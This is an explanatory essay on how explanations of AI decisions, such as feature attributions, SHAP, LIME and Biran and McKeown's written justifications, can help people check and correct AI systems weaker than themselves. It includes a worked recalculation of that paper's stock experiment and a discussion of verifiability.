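# Using explanations to check and correct AI systems that are weaker than people

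## Background: AI weaker than people, and what explanations are for

An explanation of an AI decision is any account a person receives of why the system made it. Expert systems, which applied hand-written rules, already came with explanations in the 1970s. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) traces the name explainable AI, or XAI, to 2016, when the US defence research agency DARPA called for proposals under that heading. When a system does a task worse than the people who use it, an explanation has two uses. It can help a reviewer, the person who may accept, reject or correct a decision, judge whether the decision is right. It can also help the reviewer find the fault behind a wrong decision and send back a correction that changes the system.

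A loan example from Tajouri and colleagues shows how the two uses connect. A bank's model uses an applicant's income, employment, debts and credit history to estimate the chance, from 0 to 1, that the applicant will fail to repay. The bank refuses the loan if the estimate is above a certain threshold. For an applicant with an income of 900, a stable job and two recent defaults, the model returns 0.8, which is over the threshold. The explanation breaks 0.8 into the model's average output over all the data (0.4), plus 0.2 for the low income and 0.3 for the defaults, minus 0.1 for the stable job.

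Suppose the reviewer is a loan officer whose predictions about repayment are right more often than the model's. Given only the score of 0.8, the officer would have to work through the whole file again. With the breakdown, the officer can go straight to the largest item, the defaults. The applicant attributes them to a short illness and has paid every debt on time since. Having seen such cases before, the officer overrules the refusal and tells the developers that lending was the right decision and that the model gave the defaults too much weight. The model has no input for illness, so the developers may have to add one, or retrain the model so that recent repayments count for more. The updated model then scores the next applicant. This process can fail if, for example, the officer is wrong about the applicant, or the breakdown misdescribes what the model computed, in which case the correction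 addresses the wrong problem.

### Weaker, on a par, stronger

The purpose of an explanation depends on how capable the system is compared with its users. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) described three stages in *Grad-CAM*, a paper about a method that highlights the image regions behind a neural network's answer. When AI is much weaker than people and not yet reliable enough to deploy, explanations help researchers find its failure modes and decide where to focus their work. When AI is on a par with people, explanations should give users appropriate trust in it. When AI is much stronger, explanations from the machine can teach people to make better decisions. They gave image classification, for categories with enough training data, as an example of the second stage, and chess and Go as examples of the third.

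For AI weaker than people, the paper's example was visual question answering, in which a system answers a question about a picture. That example is now dated, because general-purpose models take images as well as text, and their makers compare them on harder visual tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page for one of the company's strongest models, lists a score of 73.4% on a test of reading charts, up from 44.8% for the previous version. The page gives no human score alongside these figures, so they show fast progress but not whether people still read charts better.

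The scheme also leaves out weak systems that already have users, which are common. In Selvaraju and colleagues' account of the weak stage, researchers look for failures and the system has no users yet. The loan officer is a user with a decision to make today, and wants to know about this applicant before hearing about failure modes in general.

### How to tell that an AI is weaker

To compare a system with human reviewers, both work through the same cases separately, and someone scores their answers against the same standard. If the reviewers get 85 cases in 100 right and the system gets 70, the system is weaker. That result holds only for that task, that group of people and that date. Trainee loan officers might score 65 on the same files, and the same model would count as stronger than them. A new version of the model could reverse the result within months. A system that is weaker on average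 may also still be right about a particular applicant whom the officer has misjudged.

The Remote Labor Index shows how quickly such a comparison can go out of date. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes the benchmark as 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000. An AI agent attempts each project from start to finish. Human judges then compare the result with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they find the AI's work at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best rate of 2.5% at the benchmark's release in October 2025, and 15.8% for a later model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic lists 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, announced on 9 November 2026, and about 21% each for its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's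 GPT-6 Astra.

A score of 41.3% means the judges still preferred the professional's work on almost six in ten projects. Anthropic sells the model anyway, and people use it. A system can evidently be worth deploying while it is weaker than professionals across a broad range of work, and none of the three stages covers that case.

The length of a job also doesn't predict whether AI will be weaker than people at it. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken the professional and found that AI agents' success rates did not fall as the hours rose. Current models could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. People may therefore need to check a model's work on one project and have good reason to defer to the same model on the next.

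The measurement also depends on judges who can tell good work from bad. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models, where it matched the human verdicts. But it gave two newer models rates far above those from human judges, with GPT-5.5 at 17.9% instead of 6.25% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 18.8% instead of 8.33%. When asked for a floor plan and renders of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, while the 3D model that should have produced it was malformed. A judge who looked only at the picture would have passed the work, because catching the fault required opening the 3D file and inspecting the geometry.

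The Remote Labor Index uses the professional's work as the standard, so the professional doesn't get a score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to a two-sided comparison. It tested judgment by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. To make the labels dependable, the study had researchers discuss their disagreements before revising their scores, and kept only the labels in which they reported strong confidence. On the resulting 92 pairs, an experienced researcher agrees with the labels an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 60% for Claude Fable 5.

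Random guessing would score 50% on average, and with 92 pairs the sampling error on the model's score is about five percentage points. The model's lead over chance is therefore uncertain, but its deficit against the researchers is much clearer. "Right" here means agreeing with other experts, since nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, because the researchers spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal, and the model wrote little and could not search the web. The gap remains, but it applies to quick judgments. Whether a model is "weaker" than people depends on the time and tools allowed, as well as the task, the people and the date.

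### Kinds of explanation

The breakdown of the loan score is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each input pushed the decision one way or the other. The method behind it, SHAP (short for Shapley additive explanations), writes the model's output f(x) for a case x as a sum:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here φ₀ is the model's average output, and each other φ is the contribution of one input. For the applicant above, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.8. The counterpart for an image is a heat map of the regions that contributed to the answer, as in *Grad-CAM*.

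Such an explanation is local, because it concerns a single decision. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all cases. One way to get it is to average the size of each input's contribution, ignoring the sign, over many applicants. In Tajouri and colleagues' illustration, recent defaults have the largest average contribution, 0.55, followed by income at 0.35 and employment at 0.22. A loan officer needs the local figures to decide about one person, while a developer who suspects that the model relies too heavily on defaults in general would start from the global ones.

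A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. The best-known method, LIME, varies the applicant's details slightly many times, records what the complicated model returns for each variation, and fits a short weighted sum to the results. The weights then serve as the explanation. Developers can avoid the imitation by making the deciding model simple from the start, for instance a weighted sum of three inputs that anyone can read. Selvaraju and colleagues note that simple, readable systems tend to be less accurate than deep networks.

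Other explanations work by comparison. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the decision. For example, the applicant would have got the loan with an income of 1,200 and no defaults in the past year. A contrastive explanation compares the case with those that had the opposite outcome, such as successful applicants who had incomes above 1,500 and no defaults. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) lists example-based explanations among the established approaches. These show the reviewer the training cases that the model treats as most similar to the present one, and an experienced loan officer may see at once that the resemblance is superficial.

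A rationale gives reasons for an answer in sentences. Software can assemble one from templates and feature attribution scores, or a language model can write one freely along with its answer. Rationales are the easiest kind of explanation to read, and they can include considerations that a table of scores can't. But they also raise the most doubt about whether the stated reasons had anything to do with the decision.

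### Explanation and justification

In a 2017 survey, Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton distinguished interpretability from justification. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, adopts their definition of interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". A justification explains why a decision is good, and need not describe the process that led to it. A reviewer who has good reason to believe a system's answer may care little about how the system computed it.

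Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, argue that the difference between explaining how a system reached a conclusion and justifying that conclusion hardly mattered for the old expert systems. A user who saw which rules had led to a conclusion could often judge it for themselves. With machine learning the difference matters, because a doctor or a banker cannot be expected to follow thousands of numerical weights, so even a complete account of the computation gives them no grounds for belief. Biran and McKeown therefore generated a short text about the evidence for a prediction. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, is more critical of the expert systems. Many of their explanations merely put the rules into words, which proved inadequate even then, so designers began to add justifications.

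The same review warns that justification can turn into persuasion. Software that produces a good case for every output also produces good cases for its wrong outputs. This matters for weaker AI because it makes more mistakes than its reviewer would make working alone. A justification helps the reviewer only if it looks worse when the decision is wrong. For example, it should cite evidence that the reviewer can look up, or mention the evidence on the other side.

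Recent writers often use "justification" in a different, normative sense. For Tajouri and colleagues, an explanation reports what actually happened in the decision process, while a justification gives reasons meant to make the decision acceptable to the person it affects. For example, a bank might justify refusing a loan by citing a rule against lending to anyone whose debts exceed 45% of income, and adding that the rule protects borrowers and applies to everybody. Kolářová and Schmude (2026) go further in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, reserving the word for the norms and values that guide a system's deployment. They distinguish these from generated justifications, which they think merely rationalize single decisions.

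These are answers to different questions. Whether the applicant will repay is a matter of fact that the bank will eventually learn, but repayment records can't show whether 45% is a fair limit. Kolářová and Schmude allow that descriptive methods may suit fields with an objective right answer, such as medical imaging, and those are the fields where one can say that the system is right less often than its reviewers. The useful sense of "justification" for checking a weaker AI is therefore the one derived from Biran and Cotton: an account of why a decision should be believed, whether or not it describes how the system computed it.

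### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the decision, whether or not the decision was good. A reviewer checking a bad refusal needs a faithful explanation because it reveals the bad reason, whereas an unfaithful one may give a respectable reason that played no part.

Simple models that can be read directly are faithful by construction, because their weights are the computation. Most other methods approximate the model, and Mittelstadt and colleagues compare these approximations to scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An approximation fitted around one decision may be reliable there but misleading about the system as a whole. They borrow an example from Miller, in which someone believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. Hearing that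 it has three wings would not change the belief, since a bee can lose a wing, but two wings would suggest a fly. To believe that it is a spider, the same person would want both eight legs and no wings. A feature attribution assigns one weight to wings and another to legs, so it cannot show that the effect of each depends on the size of the change and on the other feature.

Researchers who can't follow a model's computation can still partly test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the input and watching the output. Kolářová and Schmude call it impossible to verify explanations of complex models against the actual decision process, because the opacity that creates the need for explanations also gets in the way of checking them, but this seems too strong. Selvaraju and colleagues covered one patch of an image after another, recorded how far the network's score fell, and found the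 results very similar to their heat maps. A test like this shows that the highlighted region matters to the answer but not how the network used it, so it supports a heat map better than it would support a paragraph of reasons.

An unfaithful explanation can be good enough for checking a single decision, but correcting the system requires more faithfulness. If the explanation for a loan refusal cites two recent defaults, the loan officer can look them up and weigh them, however the model used them. But suppose the model relied on the applicant's postcode, and the explanation named the defaults only because the two tend to occur together. The officer's feedback about defaults would not change the model's reliance on postcode, and the next applicant from that postcode would be refused as well.

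## How Biran and McKeown turn a prediction into a written justification

Biran and McKeown's method uses a model simple enough to interpret directly, so the numbers behind its explanations are faithful to what the model computes. The method selects the features (the model's inputs) that matter for one prediction, labels each by its role, and turns the labels into a short text.

Biran and McKeown first set out the labels in a 2014 workshop paper, *Justification Narratives for Individual Classifications*. In *Visualizations for Justifying Machine Learning Predictions*, a student project that rebuilt part of the method, Johnson credits Biran and colleagues with dividing the task into selecting the relevant features and discussing both the state of the model and what those features mean in the real world. *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* describes the whole process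 from model to text and tests the result on people.

Earlier user studies had suggested that words would work better than numbers. Biran's doctoral thesis, *Data-Driven Solutions to Bottlenecks in Natural Language Generation* (2017), which gives the fullest account of the method, describes one from 2000. Jonathan Herlocker and colleagues showed people various explanations for film recommendations and asked how satisfied they were. People liked simple explanations, such as the ratings that similar viewers had given or the presence of a favourite actor. Explanations that included the model's confidence, or a full graph of similar viewers, scored lower than no explanation.

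### Effect and importance

The method applies to linear classifiers, a family that includes logistic regression and the simpler support vector machines. For each possible class, such as "will not repay", a linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the features:

f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i, and θᵢ is the coefficient that the classifier learned for that feature and class. The classifier predicts the class with the highest sum. Two quantities then describe each feature:

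effect = θᵢ × the feature's value in this case

importance = θᵢ × the feature's mean value among training cases of the predicted class

A feature's effect is what it contributed to this prediction. Its importance is what it contributes on average for members of the class, which gives an expected value to compare the effect with. Either can be negative, meaning that the feature counts against the class.

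The method next sorts each feature's importance and effect into high positive, low or high negative. To set the threshold for high positive, it finds the smallest set of features that together hold over 75% of the total positive importance. The threshold lies halfway between the lowest importance inside that set and the highest importance outside it. The method sets the threshold for high negative in the same way, using the features with negative importance. It applies the same thresholds to effects, so that "high" means the same for a feature's actual effect as for its expected one. Developers can change the 75% setting.

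### The eight roles

Biran and McKeown combine the three levels of importance with the three levels of effect, which gives nine cells. They call eight of them narrative roles. The ninth is "negligible", and they leave features in that cell out of the text.

| Effect | High positive importance | Low importance | High negative importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| High positive | Normal evidence | Exceptional evidence | Contrarian evidence |
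| Low | Missing evidence | Negligible | Missing counter-evidence |
| High negative | Contrarian counter-evidence | Exceptional counter-evidence | Normal counter-evidence |

"Evidence" supports the prediction and "counter-evidence" opposes it. A feature is contrarian if it pushes the prediction in the opposite direction from usual, which can happen only if it can take negative values. Many applications will therefore never use the two contrarian roles.

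Suppose a linear classifier predicts that a loan applicant will not repay, and uses three features with these invented numbers:

| Feature | Coefficient | Mean in class | This applicant | Importance | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past year | 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Debt, in months of income | 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Other loan applications this month | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

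The importances add up to 10. Missed payments account for 60% of the total, which is too little, but missed payments and debt together account for 90%. These two features therefore have high importance, and the threshold is 2, halfway between 3 and 1. The effects of 5 and 4 are above the threshold, and the effect of 0.5 is below it. Missed payments are normal evidence, debt is missing evidence, and the other loan applications are exceptional evidence.

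A list of the largest contributions would have shown the loan officer the missed payments and the other applications, but not debt, which contributed almost nothing. The people this model has learned to recognise as non-payers typically owe six months' income, while this applicant owes only one month's. An officer who learns that has a reason to doubt the prediction, or at least to check whether the debt figure is complete. Biran and McKeown believed they were the first to consider missing evidence in such explanations, although people often rely on it in their own decisions.

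Biran and McKeown point out that missing evidence can mean either that the prediction is likely to be wrong or that the other evidence is strong enough without it. Exceptional evidence is also ambiguous. An unusually high value may be a rare but reliable sign, or it may be the only reason for the prediction. The applicant's effects add up to 9.5. If the model refuses loans above a score of 8, the same applicant with a typical number of other applications would have scored 6.5 and got the loan. The officer could ask about those two applications, and might find that the applicant was only comparing offers.

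The developer decides how much of this the reviewer sees by choosing which roles to include. By default, the text mentions every feature that isn't negligible. Biran also describes a music service that mentions only the two strongest pieces of evidence for a recommendation, and a medical classifier that reports the top features from each group. The medical text would list fever, sore throat and nausea as evidence for influenza; cough and upset stomach as missing evidence; and a skin rash as counter-evidence. A doctor could use those details to dispute the diagnosis. The music text leaves out anything that could count against the recommendation, so it would look much the same for a bad one.

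The distinction is easily lost, as it is in Johnson's version, which predicts whether a ship's passenger survived. It defines key features as those with both high effect and high importance. Missing and exceptional evidence don't meet that definition, so the accompanying text, which points users only to key features, leaves them out. Users can still find them as outliers on a scatterplot of effect against importance, but only if they know what to look for.

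### From roles to sentences

Each feature with a role gets a core message, which the software writes by filling the feature's name into a template. Biran and McKeown wrote several paraphrases for each role so that the text would not repeat itself. With the templates in Biran's thesis, the text about the applicant above could read:

> The model predicts that the applicant will not repay. The main evidence is missed payments, which provide strong evidence here, as they normally do. Other loan applications provide unusually strong evidence. Debt normally provides strong evidence too, but it does not in this case.

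The software can add secondary messages, which explain why a feature might matter in the real world. These are Wikipedia sentences that it collects once for each model. A sentence qualifies if its subject is a feature's name, it is short enough, and it contains at most one other proper noun. For a stock prediction, the message could be a definition of the price/earnings ratio. Many features have names that are not used in encyclopedias, such as "neutralized 5 day returns", and often get no secondary message.

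The software chooses among the Wikipedia sentences by minimising a score. The score falls when a sentence mentions the same things as the core messages, and when the chosen sentences are about similar types of things. It rises with each sentence added, so most texts stay short and keep to one or two themes.

The order of the messages comes from a statistical model of how sentences in ordinary documents follow one another. The prediction always comes first, and the model then picks each next message partly at random, with a preference for keeping messages about the same feature together. It also picks the relation between neighbouring messages. It may contrast two messages only if one supports the prediction and the other opposes it, and it may join them with a phrase like "in addition" only if both are on the same side or concern the same feature. Missing evidence counts as opposing. A reviewer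 can therefore treat a contrast word as a sign of a real conflict in the evidence. However, the software leaves out the connecting phrase half the time, so a reviewer who relied on such words would miss some conflicts.

The software derives the core messages from the roles by fixed rules, so it cannot invent a reason, but it leaves out a lot. The officer can't tell from the sentence about debt whether the applicant owes much or little, or how far the figure is from normal. "Strong" covers any effect above the threshold, whether slightly or tenfold. The Wikipedia sentences add knowledge about the world, but a definition of the price/earnings ratio is just as true when the prediction is wrong, so it can make the text more convincing without making the prediction more likely to be right.

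Biran and McKeown released the method as a Java package called PreJu. Developers can supply each feature's effect and importance in a file, or connect PreJu directly to two of the classifiers in Weka, a machine learning toolkit. Biran's Columbia University web page, which hosted the package, now carries a notice that it is no longer maintained.

### The stock experiment

To find out whether the text helps people judge predictions, Biran and McKeown trained a logistic regression model to predict whether a share price would be higher or lower after ten business days. They trained it on two years of daily prices for S&P 500 companies, using 23 features such as recent returns, momentum and the price/earnings ratio. On the day after the training period, its predictions for those companies were right 58.5% of the time.

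The experiment used the model's predictions of 7 July 2016 for 487 of the companies. Through a crowdsourcing site, 33 people with no special experience of investment or machine learning answered 1,948 questions, which matches one answer for each company in each of four conditions. They saw the prediction alone, with a chart of the key features' effects, with the written justification, or with both. The chart resembled the one that LIME produces. Biran and McKeown hid the company names so that nobody could use outside knowledge, and promised relatively large bonuses to the two people who made the most virtual money.

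For each stock, annotators chose whether to buy or avoid it, reported whether the information had helped, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. In the results below, accuracy is the share of choices that matched what the stock did. Precision is the share of bought stocks that rose, recall is the share of rising stocks that annotators bought, and F1 combines precision and recall. Agreement is the share of choices that followed the model's prediction.

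| Condition | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Returns | Agreement with the model | Found the information helpful | Satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 23.85% | 56.57% | 15.51% | 24.35 | 1.71% | 85.22% | 45.79% | 2.54 |
| Chart | 28.67% | 63.16% | 23.27% | 34.01 | 2.10% | 81.93% | 78.44% | 3.17 |
| Text | 29.10% | 64.57% | 22.71% | 33.61 | 2.79% | 83.98% | 75.36% | 3.21 |
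| Text and chart | 32.17% | 68.09% | 26.59% | 38.25 | 2.42% | 81.31% | 84.39% | 3.38 |

Biran and McKeown conclude that any justification makes people more accurate and that text adds something to a chart. In their tests, accuracy was significantly higher with text and chart together than with the chart alone, but accuracy with text alone did not differ significantly from either. They interpret the lower agreement with the model as a sign that the justifications gave people enough information to sometimes see that it was wrong. They also noticed that recall was low. The annotators "behaved like fearful investors" and mostly disagreed with the model by refusing to buy stocks it predicted would rise.

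### A recalculation of the results

Biran and McKeown do not report how many of the stocks rose, but their figures are enough to calculate it. The calculations that follow do not appear in their paper.

Let b be the share of stocks that rose, and A, P and R the accuracy, precision and recall. An annotator can be wrong by avoiding a stock that rises, which happens in a share b(1 − R) of all cases. An annotator can also buy a stock that fails to rise. Since bR of all cases are bought stocks that rose, and bought stocks rise at the rate P, these failures make up bR(1 − P)/P. Together they account for all the wrong choices:

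1 − A = b × [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

For the prediction-only condition, this gives 0.7615 = b × (0.8449 + 0.1191), so b is 0.79. The other three conditions give the same value. About 79% of the stocks rose, so somebody who bought every stock without reading anything would have been right that often. The best condition in the experiment reached 32.17% and the model reached 58.5%, both below 79%, although nobody could have known on 7 July that the market would rise so broadly.

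The percentages are precise enough to recover the underlying counts. All twelve figures for accuracy, precision and recall match a set of 457 stocks in each condition, of which 361 rose:

| | Prediction only | Chart | Text | Text and chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks bought | 99 | 133 | 127 | 141 |
| Of those, rose | 56 | 84 | 82 | 96 |
| Stocks avoided | 358 | 324 | 330 | 316 |
| Of those, rose | 305 | 277 | 279 | 265 |
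| Correct choices | 109 | 131 | 133 | 147 |

In every condition, the stocks that annotators bought rose less often than the stocks they avoided. Buying stocks at random would have given a precision of about 79%. The justifications brought annotators closer to that figure, but no group reached 70%.

Much of the gain in accuracy could also have come from the justification making people more willing to buy. People who saw the text and chart bought 42 more stocks than people who saw only the prediction, and made 38 more correct choices. In a market where 79% of stocks rise, switching 42 randomly chosen stocks from "avoid" to "buy" would add about 24 correct choices on average (42 × 0.79 gained, minus 42 × 0.21 lost). The remaining 14 or so might reflect better judgment of which stocks to buy.

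The evidence that adding text to a chart helps is even weaker. People made 147 correct choices with both and 131 with the chart alone. If all the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. A test that compared the two answers about each stock could give a stronger result. But each person answered about 59 questions on average, so a few unusually good or bad investors could have shifted the totals.

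A more serious problem is that the agreement figures are inconsistent with the accuracy figures. Annotators in the prediction-only condition followed the model 85.22% of the time, so they departed from it on 14.78% of the stocks. If the model was right on 58.5% of the stocks and every departure was a mistake, the annotators would still have been right on 58.5 − 14.78 = 43.7%, but their reported accuracy is 23.85%. The same calculation gives minimums of 40.4% for the chart, 42.5% for the text and 39.8% for both together, all well above the reported values.

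Missing stocks don't explain the conflict. The agreement figures match counts out of 487 (415 of 487 is 85.22%), so 30 answers per condition seem to have dropped out of the accuracy figures. Even if the model got all 30 of those stocks right, it would still have been right on 255 of the remaining 457. Annotators disagreed with the model on at most 72 stocks, so they would have made at least 183 correct choices, or 40%.

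The 58.5% might describe a different day from the one in the experiment, and the model could have done much worse on these stocks. That would remove the conflict with accuracy but leave another. According to the paper, the model predicted rises and falls about equally often, so it predicted a rise for roughly 244 of the 487 stocks. When annotators saw only the prediction, they bought 99 of 457 stocks, which means at most 129 of 487 even if they bought all 30 of the others. They must therefore have avoided at least 115 stocks that the model predicted would rise, but an agreement of 85.22% allows only 72 disagreements of any kind.

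The published figures therefore cannot all come from the same answers to the same predictions. The arithmetic doesn't show which measure is wrong, or whether correcting it would change the ranking of the four conditions. The reported improvement may be real, but the table is too inconsistent to establish its size or to show that people disagreed with the model mainly when it was wrong.

Even if the table were consistent, the experiment would not have tested an AI weaker than the people judging it. On the published figures, the annotators were right far less often than the model, and they lacked the expertise to question a momentum score. Their position differed from that of a loan officer who knows something about an applicant that the model doesn't. The model also didn't change when an annotator rejected a prediction, and nobody asked the annotator which piece of evidence had seemed wrong.

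### Limits of the method

Biran and McKeown name correlated features as the main weakness. When several features measure nearly the same thing, the model can divide the weight among them, so each looks unimportant. Suppose the threshold is 2, and three measures of recent momentum each have an importance and an effect of 1.5. All three count as negligible, so the text mentions none of them, although together they contribute 4.5. The stock model was vulnerable to this problem because it measured momentum over 2, 5, 10 and 30 days and compared the current price with its recent high over the same four periods. Biran and McKeown suggest merging correlated features into groups. They also consider principal component analysis, which replaces the original features with weighted mixtures of them, but a reader would find the mixtures hard to interpret.

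The method also needs a linear model. For a neural network, the 2017 paper proposes fitting a linear approximation around the prediction with a method such as LIME. Biran's thesis leaves such models to future work. If an approximation is used, "normal evidence" describes the approximation, and the text is only as faithful to the network as the approximation is. The sentences are equally definite either way, so a reader can't tell from the wording whether they describe the model itself or an approximation.

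Biran's thesis discusses a distinction that Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko drew in 2008 between explaining how a model arrives at a prediction and explaining what causes the outcome in the world. The two explanations tend to converge as a model improves, so the distinction matters most for weaker models, where an explanation can be right about the model and wrong about the world. In a text about a weak model, "strong evidence" may accurately describe the model's reliance on a faulty pattern. This is useful to a reviewer who reads it as a statement about the model, but misleading to one who reads it as a fact about the applicant.

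Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, offer a different calculation that addresses some of these limits. Their weight of evidence compares how likely a piece of evidence e is under the predicted class h with how likely it is under an alternative h′. It fits into Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability:

log [P(h | e) / P(h′ | e)] = log [P(h) / P(h′)] + log [P(e | h) / P(e | h′)]

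The left side is the conclusion, expressed as log odds, the first term on the right is the starting odds, and the last term is the weight of evidence. In one of their examples, a fever doubles a patient's odds of having flu. If one patient in a hundred has flu, the odds go from 1:99 to 2:99, so a patient with a fever still has only about a 2% chance of having it. Showing the two terms separately guards against the well-known mistake of judging by the evidence and forgetting how rare the condition is. Biran and McKeown's roles describe only features, so a reader who sees "strong evidence" does not learn how common the class was to start with.

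The calculation also lets developers group related features and give each group a single weight, which deals with the momentum problem. It always compares the prediction with an alternative, whereas effect and importance in Biran and McKeown's method concern only the predicted class. With three or more classes, a feature could have an equally high effect for the predicted disease and the next most likely one, and the text would present it as strong evidence even though it did nothing to distinguish them.

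These gains make the explanation harder to read. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues interviewed ten machine learning practitioners as they used the tool. Most could answer questions with it, but some struggled with the starting probabilities. If practitioners struggle with these, loan officers probably will too. The study did not measure whether anyone became better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

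### Later systems that write from feature scores

Biran and McKeown's approach needed templates for each role. Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei, in *Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions*, trained language models to write the text instead. Eight computer science experts wrote descriptions of charts showing feature scores from SHAP, LIME and two similar methods. Of the 700 descriptions, 469 passed a manual check that they were accurate and answered the questions set. Even people who understand these charts evidently tend to make errors when describing them.

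Burton and colleagues then trained two models, BART and T5, on the descriptions that had passed. During training they replaced every feature name with a placeholder such as F4, and put the real names back only in the finished text. This kept the models from learning shortcuts tied to particular names, but it also meant they couldn't add anything about what a feature means, which the Wikipedia sentences had done. The output was fluent and mostly accurate, and in a separate test T5 answered 91% of questions about the scores correctly.

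One of the expert-written examples is about a wine that a classifier labels "high quality" with a probability of 94.37%. The text calls this the likelihood that the label is correct, and describes some minor features as "further cementing the belief in the decision". But the figure is the classifier's own output. It equals the chance that the label is correct only if the classifier's probabilities match how often it is right, and a weak model can be confident and wrong. A model trained on such texts will learn to describe confidence as correctness, which is especially unhelpful to someone reviewing a weaker AI. Biran and McKeown's templates at least attribute the prediction to the model and make no claim about how likely it is to be true.

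Current systems mostly skip the training and give the scores to a general-purpose language model with instructions. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a toolkit for comparing explanation methods on text classifiers, uses the language model only to put existing scores into words, because asking it why the classifier made a decision could produce unfaithful reasons. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), on energy systems, gives the language model a ranked list of the top features and the direction of each one's influence instead of an image of the chart.

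Such systems can explain any model for which someone can compute feature scores, including neural networks, so they are not limited to linear classifiers. They can also answer questions. For example, *HuntGPT*, which *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reviews, lets security staff ask about a predicted threat and possible responses to it. With a template or a chart, a reviewer cannot ask what would count against the prediction.

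Systems that write justifications often leave out the comparison with the typical case. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that flags bank accounts which may belong to money mules, people who pass on stolen money for criminals. For each flagged account, it computes SHAP scores for 280 features and keeps the ten largest, ignoring the sign. The language model receives the name, value, score and direction of each of these features and writes a text for the fraud analyst. SHAP measures a feature against the average over all accounts. Suppose almost every known mule account forwards money within hours, and this account forwards it at an ordinary pace. The score for that feature may be close to zero, and if so, the language model never receives it. Biran and McKeown's method would have labelled the feature missing evidence, and an analyst might have closed the case because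 of it.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) keeps part of the comparison. Its language model gets a table of each feature's score, value and average, so the model can write that a football team's two goals were above the average of 1.5. Averages for the predicted class would be closer to Biran and McKeown's measure of importance and would need only one more column.

A language model can also write something that the scores don't support, which a fixed template can't. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, the model that writes the text revises it after separate feedback on faithfulness and coherence. In the money mule system, the language model is instructed to use only the ten features supplied and to avoid speculation, and experts rate the texts from time to time. Both approaches check whether the text matches the scores, so if the scores misdescribe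 the classifier, a text that passes will repeat the mistake.

*NEURON* (2026), a system for clinical predictions, measured how well its texts matched the SHAP scores and how good the texts were. The texts mentioned features that accounted for 94.2% of the total SHAP contribution. On a scale that the developers designed to reflect human needs, the texts scored 0.807 overall, against 0.558 for the raw SHAP output. For helping a reader make sense of the prediction, they scored 0.793, against 0.270. The texts are easier to follow than the SHAP scores and lose little of their content. But a text about a wrong prediction can be just as complete and readable, so these measures don't show whether a doctor would catch more errors with it. The stock experiment had faults in its results, but it did ask people to act on each prediction and then compared their choices with what happened.

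## When checking a weaker AI beats working alone

People who are right more often than an AI system gain from its answers only if they can pick out cases where it is right and they would have been wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations rarely help with this, because most of them don't let people verify whether an answer is correct.

The standard is complementary performance, which means the person and the AI do better together than either does alone. If the AI is weaker, the team has to beat the person working alone. The usual obstacle is over-reliance, which *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept. Under-reliance means rejecting the AI's right answers.

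### The argument from verification

Fok and Weld consider a single decision. The AI recommends an answer, perhaps with an explanation, and a person makes the final choice. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A person who can't tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones can only trust them all or ignore them all.
2. Trusting them all gives the AI's accuracy and ignoring them all gives the person's, so neither policy produces complementary performance.
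3. An explanation therefore improves decisions only so far as it lets the person verify the answer.
4. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, which rarely shows whether the answer is correct.
5. Many tasks don't allow easy verification with any explanation.

They conclude that explanations will seldom produce complementary performance. The argument doesn't cover other uses of explanations, such as debugging a model.

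Their main example is a maze. The AI judges whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and highlights the path it found. A person can then check the answer by following the path to see whether it crosses a wall, instead of having to solve the maze. They can accept the answers that pass and spend their effort on the rest, so the person and the AI together can do better than the person alone, even if the AI is usually wrong.

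Fok and Weld compare the path to a certificate in computer science, which is a proposed solution that is quick to check even if finding it is slow. One example is colouring the points of a graph, some of which are joined by lines, with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Finding such a colouring can take exponential time, but checking one only requires looking at each line once. A maze is not hard for a computer in this sense, but a person also takes longer to solve one than to check a path through it.

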